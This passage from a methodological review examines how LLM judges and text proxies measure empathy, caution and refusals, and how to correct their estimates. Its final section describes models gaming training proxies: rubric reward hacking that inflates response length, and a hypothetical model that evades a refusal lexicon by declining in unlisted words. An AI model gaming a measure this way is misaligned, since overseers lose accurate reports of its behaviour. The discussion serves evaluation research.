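A high correlation between two ratings does not prove a halo effect, because the traits themselves may go together. Students who argue well, for example, often have good grammar. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore used a statistical model that predicts the score a judge gives an essay on each criterion from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Residuals correlate when a judge who scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted.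 The average of these correlations is the measure of halo.

The LLM judges had a median halo of .19 on the first set of English essays and .37 on the second. The two trained people who had scored the same essays had .36 and .47 on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second, so the judges were no worse than people in this comparison. But when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human scores alone, the human values fell to between .00 and .26. The measure therefore depends heavily on how it is calculated, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. If people are as prone to halo as judges, agreement with human ratings cannot rule out halo in the judges' ratings.

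Scoring each criterion in a separate request cut the median halo from .31 to .16 in six of the cheaper judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses the same procedure for its main results. Separate requests stop one score from influencing the next, but a judge asked only about empathy can still give an answer a higher score because it is good in other ways.

### An empathy score checked against other models

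*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a nine-dimension rubric for emotional support. The dimensions include naming the user's feelings accurately and withholding unwanted advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each dimension from 1 to 10.

To check that the scores reflect more than this judge's preferences, the researchers had four other models rate, on a 1–10 scale, the overall quality of the empathic support in 50 conversations, without showing them the rubric. The average of the four ratings had a rank correlation of .748 with the average rubric score. The correlations for individual models ranged from .47 to .73, and one model returned usable ratings for only 27 conversations.

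This convergent evidence makes it unlikely that the rubric captures only one judge's preferences. But a shared preference for good answers would produce the same correlation. The raters' instructions covered quality as well as empathy, and the check included no ratings of anything else. If the four models had also rated how clear and useful the replies were, and those ratings had also correlated .75 with the rubric, the correlation would not have been specific to empathy.

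A single dimension accounts for 71% of the variance in the nine rubric scores, about as much as if every pair of scores correlated .67. A halo effect could explain this, but so could real differences between models, since a more capable model may be better at most aspects of support.

Huang and colleagues also applied the rubric to conversations between human volunteers and people seeking support. The participants had rated these conversations themselves.

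| Rubric score compared with | Conversations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic ratings from four LLMs | 50, with models | .75 |
| Three other LLM judges using the rubric | 74, between people | .75 to .85 |
| Supporters' ratings of their own relevance | 65, between people | .40 |
| Seekers' ratings of the supporter's relevance | 65, between people | .30 |
| Seekers' ratings of the supporter's empathy | 65, between people | .17 |

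The LLM judges agreed with one another far more than with the people who had received the support. The rubric score correlated slightly more strongly with seekers' ratings of relevance than with their ratings of empathy, although with 65 conversations this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the participants' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, a narrow range that weakens any correlation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet had people apply the same rubric.

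There is better evidence that the judge measured something other than general quality for one of the nine dimensions, advice restraint. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, this score fell by 2.44 points while the average of all nine fell by only .32. A judge that rated only general quality could not have produced that pattern. A separate text measure showed that GPT-5 gave unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not to advise unless asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points. Two judges from other developers found smaller increases of 1.67 and 1.50 points. The comparison with holistic ratings tested the average score, which changed little when advice restraint fell.

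Human judgements of which conversation is better leave the same ambiguity. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a ranking based on people's preferences between conversations correlated at .75 with LLM empathy scores, but preference is almost by definition a measure of general quality. None of the six components of the empathy score significantly predicted when people and models would agree. This would be expected if both were responding to an overall impression, but the components may also have been too closely related to separate.

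### Holding quality constant

Researchers can test this rival explanation by also collecting ratings of quality. Suppose a proxy correlates .50 with rated empathy and .60 with rated quality, and the two ratings correlate .70. If the proxy and rated empathy were linked only through quality, they would correlate .60 × .70 = .42. The observed correlation is only .08 higher, and the partial correlation with quality held constant is about .14. Quality alone explains 49% of the variance in the empathy ratings, and adding the proxy raises this to 50%.

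Even the .14 may be too high. Quality ratings contain random error, so controlling for them removes only part of the influence of quality. If their reliability is .80, correcting for the error changes the partial correlation from .14 to −.05. Halo effects can instead make the .14 too low. When the same people rate both empathy and quality, their general impression of a response may inflate the .70 correlation between the two ratings. If using separate groups of raters reduced that correlation to .50 and the other correlations stayed the same, the partial correlation would be .29. Researchers should therefore use different raters for empathy and quality, and enough of them to make the quality ratings reliable.

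Quality and empathy may also overlap. A reply that misunderstands why someone is upset is both poor and unempathic, so controlling for quality would remove some of what the empathy score should measure. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by replacing the single quality rating with ratings of features outside their definition of empathy, such as factual accuracy, completeness and formatting.

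The definition also has to specify whose view counts. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that encourage physical activity, an LLM judge gave the deliberately unempathic version much lower scores on three components of expressed empathy, but some users rated that version as the most empathic. An accurate score for empathy in the text can therefore fail to predict how empathic users find the chatbot.

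A company choosing between two support chatbots may not care whether a score reflects empathy or general quality. The distinction matters when the claim is about empathy itself, or when the measured trait and general quality diverge. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers tended to be longer and that preference was negatively associated with safety ratings. A safety score that followed general preference would then favour the less safe answers.

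### Adjusting for length and style

Researchers have three main ways to separate style from substance: statistical adjustment, comparing answers that already match in style, and rewriting answers to change one feature at a time. The best-known example of adjustment is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 because the judge favoured long answers. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same method and describes its three parts, which in simplified form are

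P(judge prefers the model) = σ(ability difference + φ × tanh(length difference) + instruction difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, φ is the strength of the length effect, and tanh makes each additional word matter less as the length difference grows. After fitting the equation to the judge's choices, researchers set the length difference to zero and calculate how often the model would win.

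Chatbot leaderboards that rank models by users' votes adopted a similar method, called style control, later in 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies it to a French leaderboard. The standard calculation estimates a rating for each model from its wins and losses, with a gap of 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. Style control also includes in this calculation how the two answers differ in length, formatting and other features. If model A is 60 points ahead of model B, it wins about 59% of their contests. If A's longer answers account for 40 of those points, the remaining 20 correspond to a win rate of 53%.

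Two studies tested which style features to control for. In *WorldPM* (2025), which trained models to predict people's preferences, length mattered more than formatting, and controlling for both worked better than controlling for either alone. *Decentralized Arena* (2025), in which models judge one another, compared its rankings with those of a leaderboard that already used style control. Agreement was highest when it adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold text together. Because the leaderboard makes the same kind of adjustment, this agreement does not show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

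It is hard to tell whether the effect of length is a bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this effect almost disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers. The judges apparently rewarded something in the longer answers that people also valued, although people may share a bias towards length.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how adjusting scores for length could go wrong. For each of six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between .60 and .74. But one of the two model families tested wrote 2.3 times as much as the other, and their average scores were almost equal, at .875 and .868. Longer answers to the same question covered more of the rubric, but the wordier family did not cover more of it than the other family. If researchers used the within-question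 slope to adjust the comparison between families, they would lower the wordier family's scores to correct for an advantage it did not have.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated the slope of score against length from an experiment. Two models answered 406 clinical cases under instructions to be concise, to answer as usual or to be detailed. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters in one model and from about 820 to 2,500 in the other, and the scores rose too. However, asking for more detail also changes what the model says. The researchers used this slope to adjust the scores of all ten models in the benchmark and warn that length still influences the adjusted scores.

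Splitting a rubric by type of item can help show where its ratings follow general response quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguished items that reward including something from items that reward leaving something out. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and longer responses met more of the first kind of item but not more of the second. An empathy rubric made up mostly of the first kind, such as naming a feeling or offering reassurance, would therefore tend to favour long replies. An item that rewards holding back advice is an example of the second kind.

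### Comparing answers that already match

Comparing only answers of similar length, as *UMAS* did for uncertainty scores, avoids assumptions about the shape of the length effect, but it requires enough overlap in length between the groups. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, used the method on requests for advice. One group of users wrote long requests with little information, and models gave them shorter and vaguer replies without asking for clarification. The researchers found the same contrast in each of five bands of request length, so request length cannot explain it.

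*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs that a model produced at three levels of quality. In 99.3% of the pairs, the better output was also the longer one. Human annotators chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but neither matching nor regression could show whether they were responding to quality or length, because there were almost no pairs in which the shorter output was better.

The researchers therefore generated new outputs with the length difference reversed and showed them to returning annotators. If this changes only the length, half the drop in the preference for the better output is the effect of length. For instance, if the preference had fallen from 67% to 57%, length would have accounted for 5 percentage points and everything else for the remaining 12 above chance. But a model that has to shorten an excellent answer may leave out some of what made it excellent. The researchers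 accept that their calculation does not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) encountered the same difficulty with ratings of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. In one category of prompts, the correlation between response length and sycophancy score reached .55, either because the judges reacted to length or because replies with more praise were longer. In another category it was −.16, because the most sycophantic replies were short and gushing. A preference for length alone would not explain this reversal, but the data were insufficient to determine how much such a preference affected scores in other categories. The study recommends holding length fixed in the experimental design.

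### Rewriting one feature at a time

Rewriting the same answer keeps most of its content constant. To test an empathy judge, researchers could take one reply and produce four versions, with plain or warm wording and with incomplete or complete advice. Suppose the judge gives these empathy scores:

| | Plain wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete advice | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Complete advice | 5.5 | 7.5 |

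Warm wording adds 2.0 points to the judge's empathy score and complete advice adds 1.5, so the score responds to completeness three-quarters as strongly as to warmth. These differences correspond to the loadings a (for the construct) and b (for the nuisance factor) in the first section. The comparison is fair only if the two edits are about equally large, which people would have to judge. People should also rate the empathy of the four versions, since they too may consider complete advice more caring.

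*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on formatting. Four of the five judges preferred the version with markdown headings, lists and bold text in 73% to 97% of pairs, while the humans preferred it in 57%. This suggests that most of the judges overvalued formatting, although the human figure comes from only two people and 30 pairs. The study also tested length by padding some answers and cutting others. A judge may reject a padded answer for its poor filler or a shortened one for its missing content, so a preference for the longer version under both edits would be stronger evidence of a length bias than either result alone.

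Rewrites made by a language model rarely change just one thing. A model asked to make a reply colder may also correct its spelling or shorten it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses such rewrites to train reward models, describes them as approximations. *RATE* (2024) corrects for these side effects by rewriting the text twice. Suppose a warm reply scores 7 and its cold rewrite scores 5, suggesting that warmth adds 2 points. The model then makes the cold version warm again. If the result scores 6, rewriting itself has lowered the score by a point, and a fairer estimate is the difference between the two rewritten texts, 6 − 5 = 1. This works as long as the second rewrite adds no new side effects.

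### Scores that repeat but do not measure the construct

Rerunning a judge cannot reveal these biases. Huang and colleagues found that a single judge's scores varied by about .10 points (standard deviation) between runs, whereas scores from different judges varied by 1.44. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging repeated scores made them more stable, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained person's scores. The 12 judges' scores on a set of Brazilian essays all correlated between .47 and .56 with human scores, yet their averages differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

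Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared repeated LLM annotations with an external measure. They used 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, whose authors had also answered a survey. Qwen3.5-397B scored each text five times for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance given to explainability (people being able to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions). The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the runs agree, was at least .994 for each score.

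| LLM score | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | .03 | −.02 | .01 |
| Rights | .13 | .18 | .16 |
| Explainability | .07 | .07 | .10 |

The correlations with the matching survey answers, on the diagonal, are only .03, .18 and .10. Annotation noise cannot explain these low values, since correcting for it would leave all three practically unchanged. Survey answers contain error too, but their reliability would have to be .12 for a true correlation of .50 to appear as .18. The table also shows poor discriminant validity, since the LLM's rights score correlates almost as strongly with survey answers about explainability as with those about rights. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that the scores may reflect how prominent such concerns are in a text overall, which would be similar to a halo effect.

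Part of the mismatch comes from the questions, since in the researchers' summary the prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. An organisation can discuss a risk at length because it expects regulators to care about it. The survey is also an imperfect criterion, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat it as the truth. The study used one model and one consultation, so a different prompt or model might agree better with the survey.

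The two measures differed systematically by type of organisation. After the researchers put both on a common scale, business associations scored 1.0 points higher in their texts than in their survey answers, while public authorities scored 0.7 points lower. Using the LLM scores in place of the survey would therefore overstate the concern of business associations relative to that of public authorities, and the near-perfect agreement between runs would not reveal this bias.

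## Checking a proxy before use and correcting its estimates

Researchers check whether a text measure is repeatable much more often than they check whether it is valid, so faults like the one in the consultation study can go unnoticed. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose text measures of social constructs such as ideology and hate. The table shows how many papers gave full, partial or no evidence of each kind.

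| Evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Both counts of 1 come from a single paper, on how teachers take up what their students say. Li and colleagues set a strict standard for full convergent evidence, requiring an independent, external measure of the same construct and counting comparison with a related proxy as partial. They chose the papers for their influence and report no second, independent coding, so the exact counts matter less than the gap between reliability and the other tests.

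*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a larger review, but it covers benchmarks rather than text proxies. It is a different work from the chatbot-testing framework of the same title. In the review, 29 experts assessed 445 language-model benchmarks. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, although almost half of those definitions were contested. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers whose only evidence was an argument that their design came closer to what users want. Reviewers agreed only moderately on 46 papers assessed twice (.52 after correction for chance).

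### The Construct Validity Protocol

Li and colleagues propose a three-phase procedure called the Construct Validity Protocol. They wrote it for embeddings, but most of it applies equally well to a count of cautious phrases.

In the first phase, researchers define the construct and list its rivals, meaning other properties that could affect the score. For caution, these would include length, topic, politeness and general quality. They then collect anchor texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct, and score them with the measure. The experts judge whether the resulting ranking is plausible and which words seem to produce it. A borderline text for caution might explain everything the user asked and then recommend a doctor. A few such texts would probably have shown that the refusal list in Contreras's study wrongly counted "emergency services" as a refusal phrase.

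In the second phase, researchers design the measure. They can remove names and boilerplate, make texts similar in length, train the embedding to discard information about topic or author, or change the scoring formula. In the third phase, they report the evidence on what Li and colleagues call validity cards.

| Evidence | Test for a count of cautious phrases |
|---|---|
| Stability | Does the score stay the same after small, defensible changes to the phrase list or the processing of the text? |
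| Convergent | Does the count correlate with expert ratings of caution, and how reliable are those ratings? |
| Discriminant | How well do length, topic and style predict the count? |
| Incremental | How much does the count improve prediction of the ratings once length, topic and style are known? |
| Criterion | Does the count predict an outcome that caution should affect, and fail to predict one that it should not? |

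Comparing the high and low anchor texts is optional. Li and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite and consider the discriminant and incremental tests the most informative. Their stability test varies the instrument but not the task, so it would miss the shifts between datasets that Liu and Cohan found in hedges.

Li and colleagues tried three of the tests on Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotion. Their proxy used a comment's embedding to estimate the probability that the comment expressed gratitude. Eight versions of the proxy agreed well (intraclass correlation .85). Length and style predicted 2% of the variance in the score, but a set of "topic" features predicted 78%, which the protocol counts as a warning sign.

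In this case the warning is probably false. The topic features came from word frequencies in the comments, including those of "thanks" and "thank you". Together with length and style, they predicted the human gratitude labels with an AUROC of .966. The subject of a comment could hardly do that alone, so the supposed nuisance features seem to have contained the vocabulary of gratitude itself. Adding the proxy still raised the AUROC to .983. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the definition of the construct to decide which features count as rivals, and by checking that those features do not include words that express the construct.

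### Subtracting a neutral version of the text

One of the protocol's suggestions for the second phase is counterfactual neutralisation. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct but keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the score of the rewrite from the score of the original. In the notation of the first section, with C′ and Z′ for the rewrite and random noise left out, the result is

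(aC + bZ) − (aC′ + bZ′) = a(C − C′) + b(Z − Z′)

If the rewrite removes all of the construct and leaves the nuisance factor unchanged, subtracting its score from the original's leaves only aC. Suppose a = .3 and b = .9, and two answers are equally cautious (C = 1), but one is much longer (Z = 3 compared with Z = 1). Their original scores are 3.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the score of a perfect rewrite gives .3 for both. If the rewriting model also shortens each answer by a fifth, the corrected scores are .84 and .48. Subtraction then removes most of the effect of length, but the longer answer still scores higher on caution.

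It is hard to remove caution from a text without shortening it, because warnings take up space. Keeping the original length would require padding, which adds new material. The rewriting model can also remove only what it classifies as caution, so the measure depends partly on how that model classifies caution. The difference between the scores of the original and the rewrite also contains the noise in both scores.

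Whether subtraction fully removes the nuisance part of a score also depends on the scoring formula. If the score is the squared distance between two embeddings, and the construct and the nuisance factors occupy separate dimensions, the nuisance part is a separate term that subtraction cancels. Cosine similarity, which is more common, divides by the lengths of both embeddings. Removing the construct changes that divisor, so the nuisance part does not cancel exactly.

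Li and colleagues propose the method without testing it. A simple test would be to neutralise texts that people rate as having none of the construct. Their proxy scores should not change, so any change would be a side effect of the rewriting.

### Why labels are necessary

The protocol requires outside evidence because, as the first section explained, Li and colleagues argue that a program cannot identify a construct from texts alone. A case with two factors shows why. Suppose C and Z are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and define

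F₁ = (C + Z) / √2 and F₂ = (C − Z) / √2

F₁ and F₂ are also independent and normal with variance 1. Since C = (F₁ + F₂) / √2 and Z = (F₁ − F₂) / √2, F₁ and F₂ can generate any text that C and Z can. Both pairs therefore explain the texts equally well, and a program fitted only to the texts could settle on either. If it settles on F₁ and a researcher names that axis "novelty", the score correlates .71 with both novelty and the nuisance factor. Using other distributions does little to solve this problem, because a sufficiently flexible program can convert independent factors into normal ones, mix them in the same way and convert them back.

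The argument shows only that the program might find the wrong axis, and it applies only to what a program learns from unlabelled text. A researcher who puts "consult a doctor" on a list of cautious phrases is using knowledge of English that such a program lacks, and an LLM judge receives a description of the construct in its prompt. The proof therefore does not count against phrase lists or LLM judges, though that alone does not make them valid. Human labels remove the ambiguity directly. Labels that follow C exactly correlate 1.00 with C and only .71 with F₁, a difference that is easy to detect.

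Human labels reflect only what the annotators responded to. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that agrees with human labels partly because both treat African American English as toxic. Changing a comment's dialect while keeping its content would reveal this shared bias, but collecting more labels from the same annotators would not.

### Correcting a rate with labelled examples

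Once researchers have labels they trust, they can also use them to correct a proxy's estimates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the proxy detects (called recall earlier), and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. If θ is the true rate, the proxy reports

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

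Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges.

In Wan and colleagues' data, the refusal lexicon correctly classified 41 of 48 harmful responses and 965 of 992 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is .854 and its specificity .973. The observed attack success rate was 6.5%, and the correction gives (.065 + .973 − 1) / (.854 + .973 − 1), or 4.6% with unrounded figures. The corrected rate necessarily matches the human labels because the error rates come from the same 1,040 responses. The formula becomes useful when the researcher applies the lexicon to new responses.

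Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The lexicon's errors cancel out at a true rate of about 16%. This bias is another possible explanation for the low success rates the lexicon gave when Wan and colleagues altered the models' activations. The true rates were high, so the lexicon would have understated them even if its error rates had stayed the same.

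Correcting those rates with the original sensitivity and specificity raises Llama-2's from 76.5% to 89.2%, within the 86.5% to 91.5% range of six other evaluators. Llama-3's rises from 83.1% to 97.2%, just above those evaluators' highest estimate of 97.1%. These results are encouraging, but nobody labelled these outputs by hand, and the sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 48 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about .73 to .93. Across that interval, the corrected rate for Llama-2 ranges from 82% to over 100%, which is impossible.

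A corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. With n new responses, m₁ labelled true cases and m₀ labelled other cases, Lee and colleagues use a slightly adjusted version of

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. If the lexicon reported 6.5% on 1,040 new responses, the corrected rate would be 4.6% with an interval of about 2.4% to 6.8%. Even with unlimited new responses, the margin would be 1.3 points, the same as from labelling 1,040 of the new responses by hand and ignoring the lexicon. In this example the correction saves work only if researchers can reuse the old labels.

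### Error rates from another model

Reusing labels is safe only if the proxy makes errors at the same rates on the new responses. Suppose a new model declines in more standard phrases, which raises the lexicon's specificity from .973 to .99. For the same observed rate of 6.5%, the estimated true rate would be about 6.6% instead of 4.6%. At a specificity of .96, the estimate would be 3.1%, and below about .935 the formula gives a negative rate. When the target is rare, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the estimate, so researchers have to measure the error rates again for each new model.

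In Wan's study, the lexicon gave rates of 6.7% for Llama-2 and 6.3% for Llama-3. Correcting both models' rates with pooled error rates gives 4.8% and 4.4%, closer to the human figures of 4.2% and 5.0% but still in the wrong order. A shared correction divides the difference between the raw rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which enlarges the gap without reversing it unless the proxy is worse than chance.

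Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much that divisor, Youden's J, varies between models. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Two LLM judges marked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | .40 | .52 |
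| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | .64 | .67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | .09 | .38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | .18 | .53 |

In biology, the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. If Mistral Large's judgements showed a raw difference of 3 points between the models, a correction based on Qwen's answers would turn it into 8 points and one based on Gemma's answers into 32. In one of the biology comparisons, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate in favour of the less accurate one. Fiedler also simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. When J was .3 for one model and .6 for the other, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true gap than the uncorrected figures did.

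Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model and reporting J for each, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. The same correction can be used for different models only if the interval includes zero, but such an interval is not enough to justify doing so, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

Published checks often do not measure everything needed to correct a proxy's estimates. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand audit in which 63 of the 67 responses flagged by a refusal filter were real refusals, a precision of 94%. All 63 came from Llama 3.1. The filter had flagged one response each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, and both flags were wrong. Because the audit covered only flagged responses, it cannot be used to estimate the sensitivity and specificity that a correction needs. It does suggest that the filter could be improved by considering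 where a match occurs, since all 54 matches at the start of a response were refusals and all four errors were phrases in the middle of a long answer.

*Which Words a Model Fears* compared three families of LLM judge on explicit refusals in one model's responses, then used one of the judges on seven other models. The comparison covered only one model, and agreement between judges is a weaker check than agreement with people. Another classifier in the study was checked against human labels and had a specificity of .942, so a model that never refused would appear to refuse 5.8% of the time.

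### Combining many proxy labels with a few human ones

Researchers can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity by labelling a random sample of the responses they are studying. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use such a sample to measure the proxy's average error and subtract it:

estimate = proxy rate in the unlabelled set − (proxy rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

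Suppose Wan's 1,040 responses were a random sample from a much larger set in which the lexicon reports 7.0%. In the sample, it reported 6.5% where the annotator found 4.6%, an excess of 1.9 points, so the estimate is 5.1%. The margin of error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the human labels alone. Fiedler describes a refinement that gives the proxy a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (proxy rate in the unlabelled set − proxy rate in the sample)

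A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the proxy. The best weight for the lexicon is about .6, which reduces the margin to .9 points.

The basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled responses to come from the same distribution, while Rogan and Gladen's formula requires sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. If researchers switched to a stronger attack and the lexicon gave a rate of 50%, subtracting 1.9 points would give 48%. If sensitivity and specificity had not changed, the true rate would be 57%, which the formula would recover. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

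The proxy must also be developed independently of the labelled sample used to correct its estimates. If researchers add phrases to a lexicon until it fits that sample, the lexicon will look more accurate there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning. It lets some texts have a higher chance of human labelling than others. Each text gets a corrected value:

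corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

The prediction comes from a model that uses the proxy and other features of the text, π is the probability that researchers would choose the text for labelling, and R is 1 if they chose it and 0 otherwise. Suppose ten harmless responses each have a prediction of 1 (harmful) and a one-in-ten chance of being labelled, and the researchers label one of them 0 (harmless). The nine unlabelled responses keep the value 1. The labelled one gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. The ten values average zero, the true rate of harmful responses, even though all ten predictions were wrong.

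The correction works only if researchers know every text's probability of being labelled and none is zero. An audit of only the flagged responses gives the rest a probability of zero, so it cannot find cases the proxy missed. Unequal probabilities can greatly reduce the labelling needed. In Wan's data, a researcher could label all 68 responses without a refusal phrase and a random tenth of the other 972, about 165 in total. With the lexicon's classifications as the predictions, the standard error of the estimated attack success rate would be about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 165 responses chosen uniformly at random.

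Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one of them, a language model classified 500 texts for misinformation with 78% accuracy. Using its labels directly gave an average error of 9 percentage points in the estimated share of misinformation, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the method had almost no bias and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the language model was only 57% accurate, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so adding the poor proxy improved the estimate very little but did not make it worse.

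The same approach works for regressions, such as one that relates caution to model size, provided the text measure is the outcome. It doesn't correct the label of any single text. It also corrects only towards the human labels, so if annotators rate long answers as more cautious than they are, the corrected estimates will have the same bias.

### When a proxy becomes a training target

Labels collected before training may no longer apply if developers train a model to improve its score on the proxy. Training mostly increases whatever raises the score most easily. With a = .3 and b = .9, a unit increase in the nuisance factor raises the score three times as much as a unit increase in the construct. Training can also change the correlation between the two, and the proxy's earlier agreement with human ratings may have depended on it.

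The school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K is a well-documented case of a measure that became a target, although it measures the share of correct answers rather than counting words. Developers have long used it to compare models. Bean and colleagues report that performance drops significantly on new questions of a similar kind, and conclude that models had probably seen the benchmark's questions in training. They add that no one need have cheated, since techniques come to suit a particular benchmark when a field keeps selecting those that do best on it. The rubric-based training described in the previous section, during which responses grew much longer, is closer to a text proxy.

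A refusal lexicon could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer wants fewer unnecessary refusals and rewards responses that contain none of the listed phrases. The model can earn the reward by helping more often or by declining in other words. If it mostly declines in other words, and the lexicon's specificity on harmful requests falls from .973 to .80, a true attack success rate of 4.6% will appear as 23%. Correcting with the old error rates raises the estimate further, to about 25%. To find the mistake, researchers would have to label responses from the trained model or compare the lexicon with a second measure not used in training.
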